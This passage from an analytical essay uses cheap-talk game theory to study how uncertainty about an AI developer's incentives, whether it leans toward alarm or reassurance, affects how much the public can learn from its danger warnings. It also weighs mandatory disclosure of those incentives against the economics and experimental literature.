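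The errors are larger, though. Granting 0.6 means a precaution that is 0.1 too low three times in four and 0.3 too high one time in four. The average squared error in the middle of the scale is 0.03, compared with 0.01 for leans of 0.1 and −0.1. (When two leans balance exactly, this error is the product of their sizes.)

The low end of the scale also works differently, because the alarm-leaning developer wants a precaution of at least 0.3 even if its model is harmless. In one equilibrium, only the reassurance-leaning developer sends the mildest message. It does so at every danger level up to 0.363, and the public responds with a precaution of 0.182. The developer can ask for any precaution from 0.345 to 0.827 and get it. The expected loss is 0.023.

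That is worse than the 0.0087 with equal leans of 0.1. But if the public could find out which kind of developer it faced, the average loss would be 0.044. The loss would be 0.031 with the reassurance-leaning developer, which is mildly biased, and 0.083 with the alarm-leaning one, whose bias is too large for any communication. Both convey more when the public can't tell them apart, and the losses are then 0.011 and 0.059. Li and Madarász similarly find that hiding the bias lets the more biased expert communicate more precisely, and may do the same for the less biased one if the two lean in opposite directions.

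The same average lean can therefore go with quite different losses. Three cases with an average lean of 0.05 toward alarm show how much the spread costs:

| What the public believes about the lean | Spread σ² | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It is certainly 0.05 | 0 | 0.0159 |
| It is 0 or 0.1, at even odds | 0.0025 | 0.0163 |
| It is 0.1 or −0.1, at odds of 75:25 | 0.0075 | 0.0197 |

A lean might also take any value in a range. Dimitrakas and Sarafidis (2005) study an expert with such a bias, drawn from a distribution that the listener knows. The averaging rule still applies if every possible developer sends a given message over an interval of the same width. The public then subtracts the average lean, whatever the shape of the distribution.

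For example, a lean equally likely to be anything from −0.06 to 0.1 has the same average, 0.02, as the 60:40 case. It also has an equilibrium with five messages, but with an expected loss of about 0.008 instead of 0.013, because most of the possible leans are smaller than 0.1. More messages can fit near the harmless end, as when the developer may be unbiased. The average lean therefore indicates how coarse the messages are over most of the scale, but it no longer determines their total number.

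### How news about motives changes what a warning means

Outsiders often get news about a company's interests, and this news can change p without changing what the company knows about its model. Suppose the odds are 60:40 and the company announces a share sale, which some critics regard as a motive to raise alarm. If the announcement moves the odds to 80:20, only three messages remain, and the public responds to them with 0.088, 0.280 and 0.712.

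An alarm-leaning developer whose model has a danger level of 0.45 wants a precaution of 0.55. Before the announcement, it would have sent the severe message and got 0.508. Afterwards, the nearest available response is 0.712, so it sends the strongest warning and the precaution rises by 0.2. For a developer with the most dangerous model possible, the precaution falls, because the strongest warning now gets 0.712 rather than 0.805. The announcement therefore makes the public discount the gravest warnings and overreact to some middling ones.

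If the company were then caught lobbying for lighter rules, the odds might return to even. The public would learn more from the company's statements than it did before either piece of news, though it might well think worse of the company.

A lobbying campaign might also shift the odds from 60:40 to 40:60. The expected loss would stay at 0.013, but fine distinctions would move from the mild end of the scale to the severe end. The response to the strongest warning would rise to 0.902.

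The public can't know in advance which direction news about the developer's motives will favor. If the odds start at 60:40, news that is equally likely to move them to 70:30 or 50:50 leaves the average loss at about 0.013, while news that is equally likely to move them to 80:20 or 40:60 raises it to 0.017. In the running example, news about motives raises the average loss appreciably only if it could reverse the public's view of which direction is more likely. Otherwise, the benefit when suspicion fades roughly cancels the harm when it grows.

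This analysis assumes that the news changes only what the public believes. A share sale might also give the developer more to gain from alarm, which would make it lean further that way.

### If the two sides disagree about the odds

So far, the developer and the public have agreed on the odds, and each has known that the other agrees. The odds don't have to be right, because if both sides treat them as even, the public's loss is still 0.0087 whichever kind of developer it faces. The public can lose more if the two sides disagree about the odds.

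Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, illustrate the problem with a letter that calls a job candidate "very good". An employer who thinks the writer is sincere may hire the candidate, while a suspicious one discounts the praise. A sincere writer who fears the discount may write "extremely good" instead, which makes such letters even harder to interpret.

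In Miura and Yamashita's model, both sides know that the lean is small, say between −0.1 and 0.1, but they may disagree about its exact value and about what the other side believes. The model sorts these beliefs into levels. At the lowest level, both sides are sure that the developer has no lean, so it reports the danger level and the public believes it. At the next level, a developer with a lean of 0.1 expects the public to believe it, so it reports the danger level plus 0.1. A public that expects this subtracts 0.1. At the level after that, the developer expects the subtraction and adds 0.2, and a public that expects that subtracts 0.2.

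Each rung is a sensible reply to the one below. But if the developer and the public are on different rungs, the public's discount doesn't match the developer's exaggeration. The possible error grows by up to 0.1 per rung, and there is no limit to the number of rungs. Miura and Yamashita prove that, however small the largest possible lean, there are beliefs of this kind under which any precaution might follow any danger level. They assume that people who agree there is no lean communicate perfectly, and leave open whether the result holds without that assumption.

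The theorem shows what might happen but not how often. In a second version, Miura and Yamashita assign probabilities to everyone's beliefs. If the lean is at most 0.1, their formulas give errors of up to 90 on an endless scale of danger, about once in a thousand encounters. A biased developer nearly always faces a public that knows its lean and corrects for the exaggeration it expects. The developer exaggerates enormously so that the rare listener who takes the message literally raises average precaution by the 0.1 the developer wants. The average squared loss is 2.7, and it rises to about 33 if the lean is at most 0.01. Miura and Yamashita treat this version as only suggestive because it makes every danger level on an endless scale equally likely.

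The running example avoids the problem by assuming that both sides share one set of probabilities for the danger level and the lean. Miura and Yamashita show that listeners then can't interpret the same message differently, and speakers can't predict different reactions to it. If either kind of disagreement is absent, the errors have a limit, and under some conditions on the probabilities they are small on average when the leans are small. The developer's message then depends only on the danger level plus its lean, which is the precaution it wants. The table of odds uses the same fact.

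For real warnings, the assumption of shared odds is probably the weakest part of the model, because critics disagree openly about which way AI developers lean. Some disagreement does little harm. If a developer behaves as in the 60:40 case and sends its most severe warning, a listener certain that it leans toward alarm would want a precaution of 0.78, and one certain that it leans toward reassurance would want 0.88. The difference is modest because both listeners know how each kind of developer talks. If they also disagree about how much it exaggerates, the model gives no reason to expect similar responses. The scale from 0 to 1 caps the size of any error, but Miura and Yamashita say that a similar, slightly weaker result holds on a limited scale.

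### A developer that does not care about the truth

Several papers find that when a speaker's preferences don't depend on the facts, a little uncertainty about those preferences can destroy communication altogether. This doesn't contradict the table of odds, which assumes a speaker who does care about the facts. In *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) describe one such result, by Diehl and Kuzmics (2021), about a game devised by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which the facts have several dimensions. If the listener is unsure of the speaker's preferences in the way Diehl and Kuzmics assume, the game has no informative equilibrium.

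A developer might know how dangerous its model is for cyberattacks and for biological weapons, and want as much alarm as possible about both, whatever the truth. It can still credibly say which danger is worse if it likes the responses to the two possible statements equally well, because it then has no reason to lie. *Robust Communication (2025)* makes the same point about a wider class of games, in which the speaker must be indifferent between all the messages.

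That indifference is fragile, because if the public is slightly unsure how the developer weighs one kind of alarm against the other, almost every possible developer strictly prefers one of the two responses. Such a developer would make the same statement whatever the facts, so the public would learn nothing from it. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, likewise finds that slight private variation in the speaker's preferences generally makes persuasion impossible when those preferences are independent of the listener's.

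This result doesn't apply to the running example, because both kinds of developer want more precaution when their models are more dangerous. Only a developer exactly at a cut-off is indifferent between two messages. If its lean were slightly larger or smaller, the cut-off would move slightly and the meaning of each message would barely change.

The result limits what we can learn from the table of odds about a company that wants the greatest possible alarm regardless of the facts. A critic who holds this cynical view of a developer should not expect uncertainty about whether it wants alarm or reassurance to make its statements informative, unless the developer might also care about the danger.

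### If too little precaution costs more than too much

The public in the model minds a precaution that is 0.1 too low as much as one that is 0.1 too high. Someone worried about catastrophe would probably mind the first much more. When the developer is equally likely to lean either way, a request for 0.6 means that the danger level is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. If errors on the low side are three times as bad, the public's best response to that request is 0.65 instead of 0.6.

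A developer that wants 0.6 would then ask for less, the public would add more, and the messages would become coarse again. The public's extra caution has the same effect on communication as an average lean of 0.05 toward reassurance.

Restoring the balance would take odds of 75:25 in favour of alarm. An error of 0.1 on the high side would then be three times as likely as one on the low side but do a third as much harm, so in the middle of the scale the public would again be willing to grant the request. A public that fears disaster more than delay would therefore learn most from a developer that it suspects of alarmism, but not too strongly.

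The balance also depends on every danger level being equally likely beforehand. Suppose the probability falls steadily from its maximum at 0 to zero at 1. A danger level of 0.5 is then more likely than one of 0.7, by 5 to 3. Even if the developer is equally likely to lean either way, a request for 0.6 then implies an average danger level of 0.575, so the public would trim the request slightly.

### If people use only two messages

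The losses in the table of odds also assume that the developer and the public use as many messages as an equilibrium can have. At 60:40 there are equilibria with one to five messages, and, as at even odds, the theory doesn't determine which one people would reach.

The choice of equilibrium matters more than the odds do. If people only ever hear "safe enough" or "dangerous", the expected losses are:

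| Odds of alarm to reassurance | Two messages | Most informative equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.0257 | 0.0087 |
| 60:40 | 0.0259 | 0.0131 |
| 80:20 | 0.0274 | 0.0217 |
| 100:0 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |

Moving from certainty about the direction of the developer's bias to even odds reduces the loss by about a sixth with two messages, and by almost three-quarters in the most informative equilibrium. Doubt about a developer's motives therefore helps the public most when it can distinguish several grades of warning and adjust its response to each. If a legislature can only pass a strict law or do nothing, it matters much less whether the public thinks the odds are 50:50 or 80:20.

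## A developer whose lean depends on how dangerous its model is

The developers considered so far lean by the same amount whether their models are harmless or catastrophic. But a developer's lean may depend on what it has built. It might gain from alarm about a powerful model and from calm about a weak one, or the other way round. Even if the public knows how the lean varies with danger, it may not know which way the developer is leaning, because only the developer knows how dangerous its model is.

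When the lean depends on how dangerous the model is, there is only one kind of developer. If the public could see which precaution the developer wanted, it could work out the danger level exactly and respond to that rather than to the developer's wishes. The developer therefore has a reason to shade what it says, just as it does when the public knows that it always leans toward alarm. A hidden direction creates a different problem, because developers with opposite leans can want the same precaution at different danger levels.

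### Outward and inward incentives

In an unpublished manuscript of 2010, the economist Sidartha Gordon extended Crawford and Sobel's analysis to experts whose bias changes direction. He restated the main results in *Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011). His classification depends only on what the expert wants at the two ends of the scale:

- With an outward bias, the expert wants a response at least as extreme as the listener does at both ends. A developer of this kind wants too much precaution for the most dangerous model and too little for a harmless one.
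- With an inward bias, the expert wants a less extreme response than the listener does at both ends. The developer wants some precaution even for a harmless model, and less than the full amount for the most dangerous one.

An outward developer might exaggerate the danger of a powerful model, because a reputation for power attracts investors, and play down the danger of a mild one in order to sell it. An inward developer might want some alarm about every model for the publicity, but not enough to stop a release. These examples illustrate the two definitions, but nobody has shown that a real company's incentives fit either one.

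For a numerical example, suppose the developer's lean is k(θ − 1/2), where θ is the danger level. The developer and the public then agree when θ is 0.5, and their disagreement grows steadily as θ moves away from 0.5 in either direction. The bias is outward if k is positive and inward if k is negative.

| Danger level | Precaution an outward developer wants (k = 0.1) | Precaution an inward developer wants (k = −0.1) |
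|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.275 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.775 | 0.725 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

The public never chooses a precaution below 0 or above 1, so an outward developer whose model is at either end of the danger scale can't get exactly the precaution it wants. The size of the lean averages 0.025 and is at most 0.05, which is half the lean in the running example.

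### How many messages survive

Gordon proved that with an outward bias there is an equilibrium with any number of messages. With an inward bias the number may be limited, as it is in the linear example.

At a cut-off, the developer must again be indifferent between two messages, so the interval above must be wider than the interval below by four times the lean. Let s be the cut-off's distance from the middle of the scale, counted as negative below the middle. Let s₋ and s₊ be the same distances for the neighbouring cut-offs, or for the ends of the scale. The lean at the cut-off is ks, so

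(s₊ − s) − (s − s₋) = 4ks, which gives s₊ + s₋ = 2(1 + 2k)s.

Two neighbouring cut-offs therefore fix the next one. With k = 0.1, the multiplier on the right is 2.4. If the number of messages is even, one cut-off lies at 0.5, the middle of the scale. If the next one up is a distance a from the middle, the following ones are at distances 2.4a, 4.76a, 9.02a and so on. These distances keep growing, so for any even number of messages there is some a that puts the last one at the end of the scale, 0.5 from the middle. An odd number works the same way, except that the middle interval straddles 0.5 and the distances are a, 3.4a, 7.16a and so on.

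With k = −0.1, the multiplier is 1.6. For an even number of messages, the distances are a, 1.6a and 1.56a. The third is smaller than the second, so six messages do not fit, because the outermost interval would have negative width. For an odd number, the distances are a, 2.6a, 3.16a and 2.46a. Five messages fit because they use only the first three distances, but seven do not because the fourth distance is smaller than the third.

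There is also a general formula for the inward limit. Since sin(x + φ) + sin(x − φ) = 2 cos φ sin x, the cut-offs lie along a sine wave with

cos φ = 1 + 2k.

With n messages, the outermost intervals have a positive width only if they lie on the rising part of the wave, which requires (n − 1)φ/2 to be less than π/2. So

n < 1 + π/φ.

For k = −0.1, φ is about 0.644 and the bound is 5.88, so an equilibrium has at most five messages. The formula also reproduces Gordon's limits for stronger inward biases: three messages when k is between −1/4 and −1/2, and two when it is between −1/2 and −1. If k is positive, 1 + 2k is greater than 1 and no angle has that cosine. A hyperbolic sine then replaces the sine wave, and because it keeps increasing, the number of messages has no limit.

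| Messages | Outward: cut-offs | Expected loss | Inward: cut-offs | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0208 | 0.5 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.353, 0.647 | 0.0094 | 0.308, 0.692 | 0.0096 |
| 4 | 0.292, 0.5, 0.708 | 0.0056 | 0.188, 0.5, 0.813 | 0.0062 |
| 5 | 0.263, 0.430, 0.570, 0.737 | 0.0040 | 0.089, 0.342, 0.658, 0.911 | 0.0055 |
| No limit | see below | 0.0025 | impossible | – |

An inward bias doesn't always limit the number of messages. Gordon defines it only by how the developer leans at the ends of the scale, and the developer could lean in a more complicated way between them. When he studies inward biases, he therefore assumes separately that the number of messages is bounded.

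### Where the messages are precise

In the outward equilibrium with infinitely many intervals, the intervals shrink towards 0.5 from both sides, and each is about 54% as wide as its outer neighbour. The strongest warning covers every danger level above 0.768, the next covers 0.644 to 0.768, and the one after that covers 0.577 to 0.644. Infinitely many more intervals lie between 0.5 and 0.577. Near 0.5, the developer wants almost the same thing as the public, so the public can believe very fine distinctions.

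This developer's statements are vague at the ends of the scale. The public responds to its strongest warning with a precaution of 0.884, whether the danger level is 0.77 or 1. The public can't believe anything more specific, because a developer at 0.85 wants a precaution of 0.885 and would use a phrase that was supposed to mean 0.885.

The inward developer has the opposite pattern. With five messages, its strongest warning covers only danger levels above 0.911, and the public responds with a precaution level of 0.956. Developers of somewhat less dangerous models don't want that much precaution, so they don't use that warning. If a company likes publicity but fears a halt, the public can take its strongest warning almost literally.

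The inward developer's moderate message covers everything from 0.342 to 0.658, even though the developer disagrees least with the public in this part of the scale. With an inward bias, each interval must be narrower than the next one toward the middle. If the middle interval were narrow, successive intervals outward would shrink to nothing before they reached the ends of the scale.

Messages can therefore be unclear even at danger levels where the developer and its listener agree. Eliaz and Frug (2021), in *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown*, study an adviser who disagrees with the listener only in some states of the world. They use an "infection-like" argument to show that these states, even if very rare, make messages coarse everywhere. Messages are coarse even in states where both sides know, once the adviser has spoken, that their interests coincide perfectly.

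Overall, the public learns more from the outward developer. The public's expected loss can fall to 0.0025 with that developer but is at least 0.0055 with the inward one. But the ranking reverses for the most dangerous tenth of models, where the average squared error is about 0.005 with the outward developer and 0.002 with the inward one. A government that worries mostly about extreme models might prefer advice from the inward developer.

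### When the point of agreement moves

The outward result requires the two sides to agree at some danger level on the scale, though not necessarily in the middle. Munif, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response*, apply this to electricity. In their model, an operator decides how much power each household gets after the household sends a message about how urgently it needs power. The household pays a fixed price per unit, while the operator takes into account that each further unit costs more to supply. A household with an urgent need therefore tends to want more than the operator would give it, and one with little need may want less.

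The price determines the level of need at which household and operator agree. If the household could have that level of need, the bias is outward and the number of messages has no limit. Otherwise the household always wants more than the operator would give it, or always less, which Munif and colleagues call a one-sided bias, and the number of messages is finite. They find a single price that puts the point of agreement at the average need of every household the operator serves.

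In their simulation of 15 consumers in three groups, that price gave the operator 98.9% of what it would gain from having full information rather than none. A price 1% higher made the bias one-sided, and they could then verify at most nine, five and four messages for the three groups. They caution that the number of messages doesn't measure how much the operator learns, since an unlimited number may cluster around the point of agreement. At the best price, two messages gave the operator 71.3% of the gain from full information, and twelve gave it 98.6%.

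Suppose a developer always wants 10% more precaution than the danger warrants, so that it wants 0.55 at a danger level of 0.5 and 1.1 at a level of 1. It agrees with the public only about a completely harmless model, but that is enough to allow an unlimited number of messages, with an expected loss of 0.0098. Now suppose it wants a further 0.001 of precaution at every danger level. The two sides then disagree at every level, and at most nine messages are possible. The expected loss rises only to 0.0101, because almost all the lost messages were about nearly harmless models.

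### Which of the equilibria would last

An unlimited number of equilibria makes it harder to say which one people would reach. Chen and colleagues' test is whether the developer of the least dangerous model would rather have the public know the truth, and it was designed for a developer that always leans the same way. With an inward bias, nobody wants to imitate the developer at either extreme, and it isn't obvious which of the two the test should be applied to.

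Gordon proposes a different test, which he calls iterative stability. Suppose the developer and the public start close to an equilibrium, and each repeatedly chooses the best reply to what the other did last. The equilibrium is stable if this process brings them back to it. Gordon also allows the starting point to include an extra message that only a developer at the very end of the scale would use.

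With an outward bias, no equilibrium with a finite number of messages is stable. In the five-message equilibrium above, the developer of the most dangerous model possible gets a precaution of 0.869 but wants 1.05. If a new phrase came to mean "as dangerous as possible", this developer would use it and get a precaution of 1. Developers of slightly less dangerous models would then start using it too, until it became an ordinary sixth message. The developer of the most dangerous model would again want a stronger phrase, and the developer of the safest model would likewise want a milder one. Gordon doesn't define stability for equilibria with infinitely many messages, so he leaves open where this process ends.

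Only new phrases cause the instability. Munif and colleagues prove that if the number of messages is fixed and the bias is outward, repeated best replies always lead to the only equilibrium with that many messages, provided the probabilities meet a condition, which they do in the running example. If the public insisted on five official danger ratings, it could therefore expect their meanings to settle. If executives can invent new superlatives, the vocabulary may keep growing, although in the example using more than ten ratings would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.0001.

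With an inward bias and a symmetric scale, as in the linear example, Gordon proves that the only stable equilibrium has one message fewer than the maximum. For k = −0.1, that means four messages instead of five:

- With three messages, the developer of a harmless model wants a precaution of 0.05 but gets 0.154. It would rather have the public know the truth and choose 0, so a new, milder message would catch on.
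- With four messages, this developer gets 0.094, which it prefers to 0. No new message catches on, and small shifts in the cut-offs die out.
- With five messages, no new message catches on either, but the cut-offs don't hold. If they all shift slightly upwards, each round of replies pushes them further up, until the strongest warning disappears.

Without the fifth message, the public's expected loss rises only a little, from 0.0055 to 0.0062. The message would also take a long time to disappear, because by the equations above a small shift grows by only about 0.5% per round and takes almost 140 rounds to double. If each new AI model gave both sides one chance to adjust, and the developer released a model every month, that doubling would take more than eleven years.

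Stability matters much more when the inward bias is strong. With k = −0.6, the developer wants a precaution of 0.3 for a harmless model and 0.7 for the most dangerous one. In one equilibrium, it reassures below 0.5 and warns above, which would cut the public's expected loss from 0.083 to 0.021. But if the developer moves its cut-off to 0.51, the public responds to the two messages with 0.255 and 0.755, and the developer's best cut-off becomes 0.5125. The cut-off's distance from 0.5 grows by a quarter in each such round until the developer sends only one message. The only stable equilibrium is therefore babbling, although the developer would still prefer the public to take more precaution against dangerous models than against safe ones.

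Gordon's test assumes that each side responds to the other's last strategy without looking ahead. A regulator that looked ahead could keep responding with 0.25 and 0.75, and the developer's best cut-off would then return to 0.5. The public would gain from this, but the developer would do worse, because its expected loss is about 0.026 with two messages and 0.013 under babbling.

### Compared with a hidden direction

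The linear outward developer leans by up to 0.05, toward alarm for dangerous models and toward reassurance for mild ones. A developer with a fixed lean of 0.05, whose direction is hidden and equally likely to be toward alarm or reassurance, leaves the public with almost the same expected loss, but the public's errors are distributed differently across the scale. The next table gives the average squared error in each part of the scale, assuming no limit on the number of messages.

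| | Whole scale | Danger levels 0.45 to 0.55 | Danger levels 0.9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outward lean, up to 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.00005 | 0.0052 |
| Lean of 0.05, direction hidden | 0.0023 | 0.0025 | 0.0017 |

The precaution is wrong by 0.05 over nearly the whole scale when the direction of the developer's bias is hidden. If the direction instead depends on the danger level in a way the public understands, the precaution is almost exactly right near 0.5 but can be wrong by as much as 0.116 at the ends. A regulator who only needed to know whether a model's danger was above or below 0.5 would get a completely reliable answer from the outward developer. The developer with the hidden direction would leave the regulator in doubt whenever it asked for a precaution between 0.45 and 0.55. A request for 0.52, for example, could come from a danger level of 0.47 or 0.57.

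## A rule that makes the developer reveal its interests

Governments often deal with conflicts of interest by making people declare them. In the United States, for example, investment advisers must tell clients about theirs. A similar rule could make an AI developer reveal whether it gains from alarm or from reassurance before it describes the danger of its model.

Suppose the rule works perfectly, so the public learns the developer's exact lean. If the lean is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, the rule raises the public's expected loss to 0.031. Without the rule, that loss is 0.026 with two messages and can be as low as 0.0087 with many. The rule also raises the developer's expected loss to 0.041, from 0.026 with two messages or as little as 0.003 with many.

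### Why ignorance of the lean can help

Li and Madarász compared mandatory disclosure, where the listener knows the expert's bias before the expert speaks, with nondisclosure, where the expert can convey its bias only through cheap talk. They found that in many settings both sides do better under nondisclosure. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary of the result, the listener may prefer not to know the bias if large errors harm it disproportionately more than small ones.

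Nondisclosure helps the more biased expert communicate because the listener may mistake that expert for the less biased one. The listener then discounts the expert's statements less than if it knew the expert's bias, so the expert has less reason to exaggerate. The effect on the less biased expert depends on the direction of the other expert's bias.

Suppose the public knows that a developer leans toward alarm, but the lean is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If the public knew that the lean was 0.3, it would learn nothing from the developer's messages, and its loss would be 0.083. If it doesn't know the size of the lean, there is an equilibrium with two messages in which a developer with a lean of 0.3 reassures when the danger is below about 0.03, and the public's loss with that developer falls to 0.078. But the public then discounts warnings partly because the lean might be 0.3, so its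 loss when the lean is 0.1 rises from 0.031 to 0.041. The public's average loss is 0.059 without the rule and 0.057 with it, so the rule helps slightly in this example.

If the two kinds of developer lean in opposite directions, as in the running example, both can communicate more precisely without the rule. Li and Madarász also identify settings in which mandatory disclosure prevents meaningful communication that would otherwise take place. For example, suppose the developer's lean is equally likely to be 0.3 or −0.3. If the public knows which it is, the developer can convey nothing, so the public's loss under the rule is 0.083. Without the rule, the loss is 0.058 with two messages and 0.054 with an unlimited number.

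### When the rule helps

If the developer is equally likely to be unbiased or to lean toward alarm by 0.1, the rule reduces the public's average loss. An unbiased developer can show that it has no lean, so the public can believe its exact report of the danger level and loses nothing. With the alarm-leaning developer, the public loses 0.031. The average loss is 0.0154, compared with 0.0245 in the two-message equilibrium without the rule and 0.017 in the three-message one. The most informative equilibria computed for this case without the rule leave a loss of about 0.016, only slightly more than with it.

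An unbiased developer would welcome a rule that made it reveal its interests. Its expected loss would fall to zero, from 0.022 with two messages or 0.014 with three. The alarm-leaning developer's expected loss would rise to 0.041, from 0.032 with two messages or 0.024 with three. The two kinds of developer would therefore disagree about the rule when one of them is unbiased, whereas both would oppose it if they leaned in opposite directions.

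Morgan and Stocken, whose stock analyst is also either unbiased or biased upward, nevertheless warned that making analysts' incentives more transparent might reduce the information in their reports. This doesn't happen in the running example, but it does with a larger lean. Suppose the developer has a one-in-four chance of being unbiased and a three-in-four chance of leaning toward alarm by 0.25, which is just large enough to make communication impossible when the public knows about it. Under the rule, the public learns the truth from an unbiased developer but nothing from a leaning one, so the average loss is 0.0625. Without the rule, an equilibrium with two messages gives a lower average loss of 0.056, because the public still learns something useful when the developer leans.

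| Possible leans | Odds | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 50:50 | 0.0087 to 0.0257 | 0.0308 |
| 0.1 or −0.1 | 80:20 | 0.0217 to 0.0274 | 0.0308 |
| 0.3 or −0.3 | 50:50 | 0.054 to 0.058 | 0.083 |
| 0 or 0.1 | 50:50 | 0.016 to 0.0245 | 0.0154 |
| 0 or 0.25 | 25:75 | 0.056 (two messages) | 0.0625 |
| 0.1 or 0.3 | 50:50 | 0.059 (two messages) | 0.057 |

The table leaves out babbling, which makes secrecy look better. If people ignore a company whose motives they can't make out, their loss without the rule is 0.083 in every row. In the running example, a rule that got them to listen would reduce that loss to 0.031. So someone who thinks the public has stopped paying attention to developers' warnings has a reasonable case for disclosure, even if the developer could be biased in either direction. The case against disclosure assumes that people who are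 unsure about a company's motives still respond to what it says, and in the way the equilibrium requires.

### Why a developer won't volunteer its lean

A developer with a lean of 0.1 or −0.1 gains by claiming the opposite one, so without a rule the public can't rely on what it says about its interests. The incentive to lie is even stronger if the possible leans are 0 and 0.1. An alarm-leaning developer that the public believed to be unbiased could name the precaution it wanted at almost every danger level, and its expected loss would fall from 0.041 to 0.0003. Both kinds of developer would say they have no lean, so the public couldn't use that claim to tell them apart.

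A single expert can't be trusted to state its bias, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that two experts may do so honestly if they compete to be consulted. In one of their examples, each expert leans upward by either 1/6 or 1/5 and claims one of the two. If the claims match, the decision maker consults one expert at random and listens to its advice. If they differ, the decision maker consults the expert that claims the smaller lean but ignores its advice.

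An expert with the larger lean could lie to beat a rival that admits to the larger lean, but the decision maker would then ignore the liar's advice. If the expert tells the truth, it has an even chance of advising a decision maker who listens. Lying helps only if the rival is likely to have the smaller lean, because then both would claim the smaller lean, and the decision maker might choose the liar and listen to it. Both kinds of expert are honest if the probability of the larger lean is between 61% and 81%.

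The drawback of this honesty is that the decision maker discards the advice whenever the experts' statements about their leans differ. If the larger lean has a probability of 70%, the statements differ 42% of the time and the decision maker's expected loss is 0.069, compared with about 0.057 if the experts made no such statements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of equilibrium serves the decision maker poorly.

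They therefore construct another example, in which the decision maker can commit to a lottery between the two experts when their statements differ. The possible leans are 0.072 and 0.2, and the larger one is rare. They conclude that the decision maker does better when the experts reveal their leans, but their comparison allows only two messages when the leans stay secret. If the larger lean has a probability of 8%, which is within their range, the method used for the running example gives an equilibrium with a third message, which only the less biased expert sends. The decision maker's expected loss is then about 0.026 when the leans stay secret and 0.027 when the experts reveal them. Competition can make experts honest about their interests, but this example doesn't show that the decision maker benefits.

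AI developers might face this kind of competition if a government chose one of them to advise it on a new rule. They would face less of it when publishing warnings on their own websites, because the public doesn't have to choose just one developer to listen to.

### If the developer can prove what it knows

The case against the rule also changes if the developer can prove its claims. In Li and Liu's 2022 paper, the expert can't lie. It either knows the facts or has learned nothing, and if it knows them, it can publish proof or stay silent. The listener can't tell whether a silent expert is hiding something or has nothing to report.

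Suppose the developer is equally likely to have a lean of 0.1 (toward alarm) or −0.1 (toward reassurance), and has a 50% chance of knowing the danger level. Without the rule, the public responds to silence with a precaution of 0.5. An alarm-leaning developer that knows the danger level is between 0.3 and 0.5 keeps quiet, because silence leads to more precaution than proof would. A reassurance-leaning developer hides levels between 0.5 and 0.7 for the opposite reason. The two ranges are symmetric around 0.5 and the two leans are equally likely, so 0.5 is the right response to silence.

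If the rule reveals that the developer leans toward alarm, the public suspects that a silent developer is hiding a low danger level, and responds to silence with 0.48. The developer now hides levels from 0.28 to 0.48, a range as wide as before. The public therefore gets no more information, and it makes a small mistake whenever the developer really has nothing to report. By Li and Liu's formulas, this adds only 0.0002 to an expected loss of 0.043.

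If the developer always knows the danger level and the public knows that it leans toward alarm, the public can treat silence as a sign that the model is harmless. The developer wants some precaution even for a harmless model, so it does better to prove every danger level above zero. The rule would then reduce the public's loss from 0.0027 to zero. With a lean of 0.1, the rule helps only if the probability that the developer knows the danger level is above about 98.6%, but with a lean of 0.23, a probability of 50% is enough.

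So the rule does almost no harm when the developer can prove its claims, and may do some good. It does the most harm when the developer can only assert them, as when an executive predicts how a future system will behave. Li and Liu find that the expert would prefer to keep its bias secret in their model too, so someone would still have to force it to disclose.

### What people do after a disclosure

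Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, cite Crawford and Sobel and write that disclosure would probably be an effective remedy if advisers and their listeners were perfectly rational. Li and Madarász show that disclosure can fail even then. The experiments Loewenstein and colleagues describe suggest further reasons it might fail among ordinary people.

In an experiment that Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, estimators guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Advisers with better information about the jar suggested values to them. Some advisers earned whatever their estimator earned, while others earned money only if the estimator guessed too high. In half of the conditions with this conflict of interest, the adviser disclosed it to the estimator in a handwritten statement. Advisers exaggerated more when they had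 disclosed the conflict, and estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for this. As a result, disclosure raised the advisers' earnings and lowered the estimators'.

A later study by the same three researchers replaced the coins with houses in Pittsburgh, whose selling prices the estimators guessed. The advisers knew the prices of comparable houses nearby and the values tax authorities had assigned. Again, estimators earned less when they learned of the conflict than when they didn't.

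The researchers tested two explanations. One is that advisers expect estimators to discount their advice and exaggerate to offset this, as they do in Crawford and Sobel's model. Many advisers who changed their advice after disclosure did exaggerate, but a smaller group toned theirs down because they expected estimators to dismiss an obvious exaggeration. The other explanation is that disclosure eases advisers' consciences. There was strong evidence that participants judged misleading advice less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

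These results apply only partly to a developer whose direction of bias is uncertain. The conflicted advisers all gained from high guesses, and the experiments compare a disclosed conflict with one that many estimators may not have suspected. Anyone who has followed the dispute over AI companies already suspects them of some bias, so disclosure would change which bias people suspect more than whether they suspect one. The finding about conscience is more worrying for a disclosure rule. A developer that had declared its interests might feel freer to slant its warnings, and the economic models don't include this effect.

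Disclosure can also make people follow advice that they trust less. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two dice with different prizes. Some advisers would win a prize only if the other person chose the worse die. When these advisers recommended the worse die, 52% of people complied if they didn't know about the conflict and 81% if the adviser had disclosed it. People who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice but more pressure to help the adviser, and Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that refusing would have felt like an accusation. The effect weakened when people decided in private or had time to think, so it is probably weaker for a citizen reading a company's report than for an official meeting its chief executive in person.

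Disclosure worked better when people also heard from an adviser without a conflict. Even then, it seemed to work only if they got both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was slanted. Li and Liu (2024) reviewed the theory and the experiments together, and they call their policy lessons preliminary.

### What AI developers must disclose now

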